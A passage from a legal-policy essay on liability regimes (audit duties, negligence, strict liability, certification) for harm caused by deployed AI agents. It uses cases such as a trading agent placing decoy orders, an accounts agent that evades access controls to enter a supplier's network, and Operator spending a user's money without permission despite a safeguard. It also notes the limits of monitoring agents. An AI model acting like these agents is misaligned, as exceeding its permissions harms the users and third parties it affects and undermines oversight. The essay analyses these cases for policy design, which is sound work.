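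A duty to audit can also become a formality. If either audit would satisfy the duty, the deployer is $0.24 million better off choosing the one that misses more, because it keeps the profits from anything the audit misses. Under strict liability, it would prefer the better audit. The duty therefore needs a standard for audit quality and someone to enforce it.

With the weaker audit, the deployer even expects to profit from the chance of wrongdoing, so it might deploy an agent that had no other use. Economists often favour strict liability because it makes people consider whether to engage in a risky activity at all. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law can do this too, because a court may find that releasing a dangerous product is careless in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it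 knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A duty that required only an audit would not cover the decision to deploy.

Hindsight could also bias juries. A jury would see a $10 million loss and a $0.2 million audit that nobody bought, and might forget that the weaker audit would probably have found nothing. Ramakrishnan expects juries to have little sympathy for a developer who says nobody could have predicted its model's behaviour. Regulators could reduce this bias by specifying the required checks in advance, but deployers might then do only those checks.

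The example exaggerates, in one respect, how much ignorance protects a deployer. A deployer that knew there was a 10% chance of such harm and skipped a cheap, effective audit would probably be reckless, and many civil rules require no more than recklessness. But that would make it safest for the deployer never to estimate the chance. Ramakrishnan warns that liability of any kind can discourage testing in this way. Test records may help a firm prove that it took care, but they may also prove that it knew of a danger, which can expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. Strict liability would only partly solve this, because evidence that the firm knew of the danger would still increase the award. A duty to test would work better, because a firm with no test records has already breached it.

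Victims, such as guests who overpay for a room or traders who lose money to a decoy order, may also never find out what caused their loss. If victims traced the harm only half the time, the deployer would skip even the better audit under both the audit duty and strict liability. A regulator could deal with this by penalising deployers who skip the audit. If that penalty were the only sanction, it would have to exceed $0.52 million, or $5.2 million if the regulator caught only one offender in ten.

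### Who can reduce the risk most cheaply?

Deployers are best placed to prevent harm from how they use an agent. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know which networks a customer will connect it to or what orders the model will place. The company could have blocked its accounts agent from outside networks for $2,000, and the trading firm could have reviewed its own records in an afternoon.

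Deployers are much less able to change the model. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on AI, argues that the developers of the most advanced models are in the best position to prevent harm. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms with "little ability to test or fix the underlying model". Kolt similarly notes that outsiders cannot see the leading models' training data and know little about how developers tested them.

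Kolt suggests allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. A court would consider what safety information each party had and whether it could change the agent's design or operation. On that basis, the developer of the accounts agent should be liable for releasing a model it knew tended to evade access controls, and the company for connecting that model to the internet. A deployer that asked for test results and received a misleading answer would have a good defence.

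A deployer's resources also affect how it responds to each rule. Suppose the deployer in the example has only $2 million of its own. If the harm occurs and it is liable, it loses that money and the $4 million it made from the strategy, and the victims bear the rest. Under strict liability, it now expects to lose $0.2 million without the better audit and about $0.24 million with it, so it skips the audit. Under an audit duty, it still buys the audit, because the audit reduces its expected loss from $0.2 million to $0.12 million. Ramakrishnan argues more generally that a developer that may go bankrupt has more reason to take care if care can free it from liability.

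Kolt doubts that monitoring will work well even for deployers with money and access. Agents may work faster and on a larger scale than any human, which makes them expensive to watch. Some of their decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard to evaluate, and others will be unpredictable. An agent can also create other agents to do part of its work, and somebody would have to watch those too. Kolt quotes law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of having humans monitor systems meant to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they could fail in the same ways, and people might trust them too much.

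These doubts are most persuasive against a duty to monitor every decision as the agent makes it. They matter less for a daily count of cancelled orders or a block on outside networks, because neither requires anyone to evaluate the agent's decisions.

### Should an AI's deployer owe what an employer owes?

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should be able to reduce the care they owe by using an AI instead of a person. They propose two ways to prevent this. A court could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or, where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the court could hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care.

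Requiring reasonable care does not fully achieve their aim. If a human trader had placed the decoy orders deliberately, the trading firm could have been liable even if it had supervised that trader carefully. With an AI agent, it would be liable only if it had been careless, so replacing the trader would still have reduced its legal risk. A presumption that the agent intended its cancellations would come closer to treating the two cases equally. Equal treatment would not help the hotel's guests, since a human manager could lawfully charge the same rates.

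One reason the law sometimes requires proof of what a person was thinking is to avoid frightening people out of lawful conduct. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required proof that the speaker had some understanding of the threatening effect, partly because people who are unsure what the law allows may stay silent. Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

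Even if liability cannot deter a program, it can still deter the program's deployer from lawful conduct. A market maker might post fewer orders if a court could mistake its honest cancellations for decoys. A hotel might stop following its neighbours' rates, even when they cut them. This objection is strongest against rules that infer wrongdoing from prices or cancellations alone. It is weaker against a duty to keep and review order records, which adds some expense for an honest market maker but still lets it cancel any order.

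Criminal punishment needs separate treatment because a fraud conviction marks a person as a deceiver, and someone who merely failed to order an audit has not deceived anyone. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, both mainly civil matters, and do not set out a separate rule for criminal punishment. A legislature that wanted to punish deployers for having no controls could create a specific offence of failing to have them, with a suitably modest penalty.

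### Keep knowledge for punishment and use control duties for civil liability

One design would still require proof of a mental state for serious crimes, but let civil claimants and regulators base a case on a deployer's lack of a required control. This would avoid punishing people without a guilty mind and give deployers a reason to examine their agents' strategies.

The main difficulty is causation. A claimant normally has to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. A claimant should therefore win if the deployer skipped the better audit, which would have stopped the strategy four times in five. The weaker audit would have stopped it only once in five, so the claimant should lose, and a deployer that expected this would not buy that audit. The audit duty in the table works only because it makes a deployer that skipped the audit pay whether or not the audit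 would have prevented the harm.

Some courts have moved in that direction. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. A statute could go further and make the deployer prove that the control would have made no difference.

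This design also leaves some victims without compensation, because a deployer can have every reasonable control and still cause harm. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard OpenAI had built to prevent such purchases. One approach Haykel examines is a no-fault scheme, which would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Such a fund could cover the $0.8 million of expected harm that remains under the weaker audit. But if every deployer contributed the same amount, the fund would not encourage any of them to find a better audit.

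### Presume knowledge when controls are missing

Alternatively, a court could presume that a deployer without adequate controls knew what its agent was doing, and let the deployer prove otherwise. If the deployer could win by showing that nobody had checked what the agent was doing, the presumption would achieve very little, because that is already its defence. If it could win only by showing that it had taken reasonable care, the rule would amount to a duty of control, except that the court would find that a careless firm had knowingly done wrong.

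A presumption makes more sense when the deployer is responsible for the missing evidence. If the trading firm had deleted its order records, a court could reasonably presume that they showed decoy orders unless the firm proved otherwise. EU product law will soon include a related rule for claimants who face excessive difficulty proving their case. According to EUbusiness, a court will be able to accept proof that a product was *likely* to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of the damage.

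US prosecutors could not rely on a binding presumption of this kind, as the plasterboard case shows, but a jury could treat missing controls as one piece of evidence about what the managers knew.

According to Ayres and Balkin, a 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance would have removed the scienter requirement for violations of securities law and imposed strict liability unless the person "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. The bill did not pass. Its advantage over a presumption of knowledge is that a court could judge whether the firm's steps were reasonable without pretending that anyone knew about the scheme.

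### Make someone strictly liable

Two recent models of strict liability focus on the companies that make AI systems instead of those that use them. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, this liability applies regardless of fault and can extend to some other parties, and the new rules cover AI and other software. Claimants must still prove a defect, so showing that an AI system was involved in the harm would not be enough.

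The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the new rules cover damage to natural persons and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must change their laws to match by that date, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third had published drafts. The Directive allows other claims under national law, so a victim could still sue a deployer for carelessness. The Directive itself would not help the supplier whose network the accounts agent entered, because the supplier is a company, or the hotel's guests, because they have suffered no injury or damage to property.

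Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states. It would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within a year

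Under the bill, a developer could not argue in defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The bill exempts independent deployers but preserves their liability under other laws. It also cancels any contract term that would make them reimburse the developer. None of the three example deployers would owe anything under the bill. OpenAI would not qualify for the deployers' exemption when running its own models, but the bill would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face only if the harm reached one of its thresholds.

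Ramakrishnan opposes general strict liability even for developers, partly because their models benefit many people who do not pay the developer. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but received only some of the benefits might withhold useful models. Strict liability could also encourage developers to keep less evidence. If a developer lets anyone download a model, victims may be unable to prove that a criminal used that model. Under a negligence rule, the developer at least has to weigh this protection from liability against the risk that a court will find the release careless.

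A legislature could instead make deployers strictly liable. This would remove the need to prove fault, but a claimant would still have to show that the agent had done something wrongful. That is easy enough to show for a break-in. Spoofing is defined by an intent to cancel orders, so the law would first need another definition, such as the harm-based test that some scholars propose. High hotel rates set without an agreement are lawful, so the hotel would not be liable for them even under strict liability.

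### Require a certificate before deployment

The most demanding design would prohibit firms from releasing or deploying certain agents until an independent examiner approved them. It is most useful where the possible harm exceeds what the firm could pay. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The table adds the costs implied by his figures.

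| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability | Total expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $0.4bn |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic measures, because it cannot lose more than its $5 billion. Under a negligence rule that treated the advanced measures as reasonable care, it would choose those, since they cost $50 million and would free it from liability. But if a court demanded the comprehensive measures, the developer would do better to keep the basic ones and risk bankruptcy. On these figures, negligence gives developers too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures, though Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive is significant. A regulator that could refuse a certificate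 would not have this problem.

A model's certificate is weak evidence of what will happen once a deployer gives the model a goal, tools and network access, and an update may make the certificate obsolete. If the certificate protected the deployer from lawsuits, the deployer would again prefer an examiner who missed problems. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the examiner itself or by letting victims sue despite the certificate.

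Some proposals offer protection from lawsuits as an incentive instead of making certification compulsory. Haykel calls this approach a "carrot", with immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers who published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Protection would require proof of both conditions, so the developer's state of mind would still matter, and a developer that had only been careless could escape liability. The public might get little in return unless someone independent checked the reports.

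Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider the opposite incentive, making a developer found liable for harm pay extra damages if it had not hired credible outsiders to look for that kind of risk. A similar rule for deployers would let small firms decide whether an audit was worth the money, but it would not address harm that victims never traced to its source.

### The designs in antitrust, securities and tort

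| Design | Antitrust (the hotel) | Securities (the trading firm) | Tort (the accounts agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge for punishment, control duties for civil liability | Useful for checking what a vendor does with rivals' data, but not against high prices that agents reach independently | The best fit, because order records are cheap to review and a regulator can check that someone reviews them | Close to existing negligence law, though a written duty to limit access would be clearer |
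| Presumption of knowledge | Could establish that the hotel knew its vendor pooled data, but not that it agreed to anything | Useful if records are missing, but knowing about a pattern is not the same as intending it | Adds almost nothing, because negligence does not require knowledge |
| Strict liability for deployers | Unworkable until legislators decide which independent prices are wrongful | Risky for honest market makers without a reliable way to tell their cancellations from decoys | The fullest compensation, if the deployer can pay |
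| Compulsory certification | Weak, because the result depends on rivals' agents | Practical for firms that regulators already supervise, with a new test after each major change | Excessive for most bookkeeping agents, but reasonable for agents with broad access to outside systems |

Control duties would change least in antitrust, because the hotel could lawfully leave its agent running even after a perfect audit. Legislators could usefully require hotels to find out whether a vendor pools confidential data and to keep the records a regret audit would need. Whether to ban high prices that nobody agreed on is a separate decision, and any such ban should apply equally to a manager who sets rates by hand.

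In securities and futures trading, a civil penalty for failing to read the order records would deter a trading firm only if it reflected both the firm's profits and the chance of getting caught. The duty to read them would also have to cover firms that trade only their own money, which can currently escape the CFTC's supervision rule. The offence of spoofing could still require intent, and would apply to traders like Coscia and to managers who discover a spoofing pattern and let it continue.

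The supplier's main obstacle in tort is the economic loss rule, which would remain even if duties of control replaced proof of knowledge. Even strict liability would not help if it covered only injury and property damage. The supplier would gain more from an exception to the economic loss rule.
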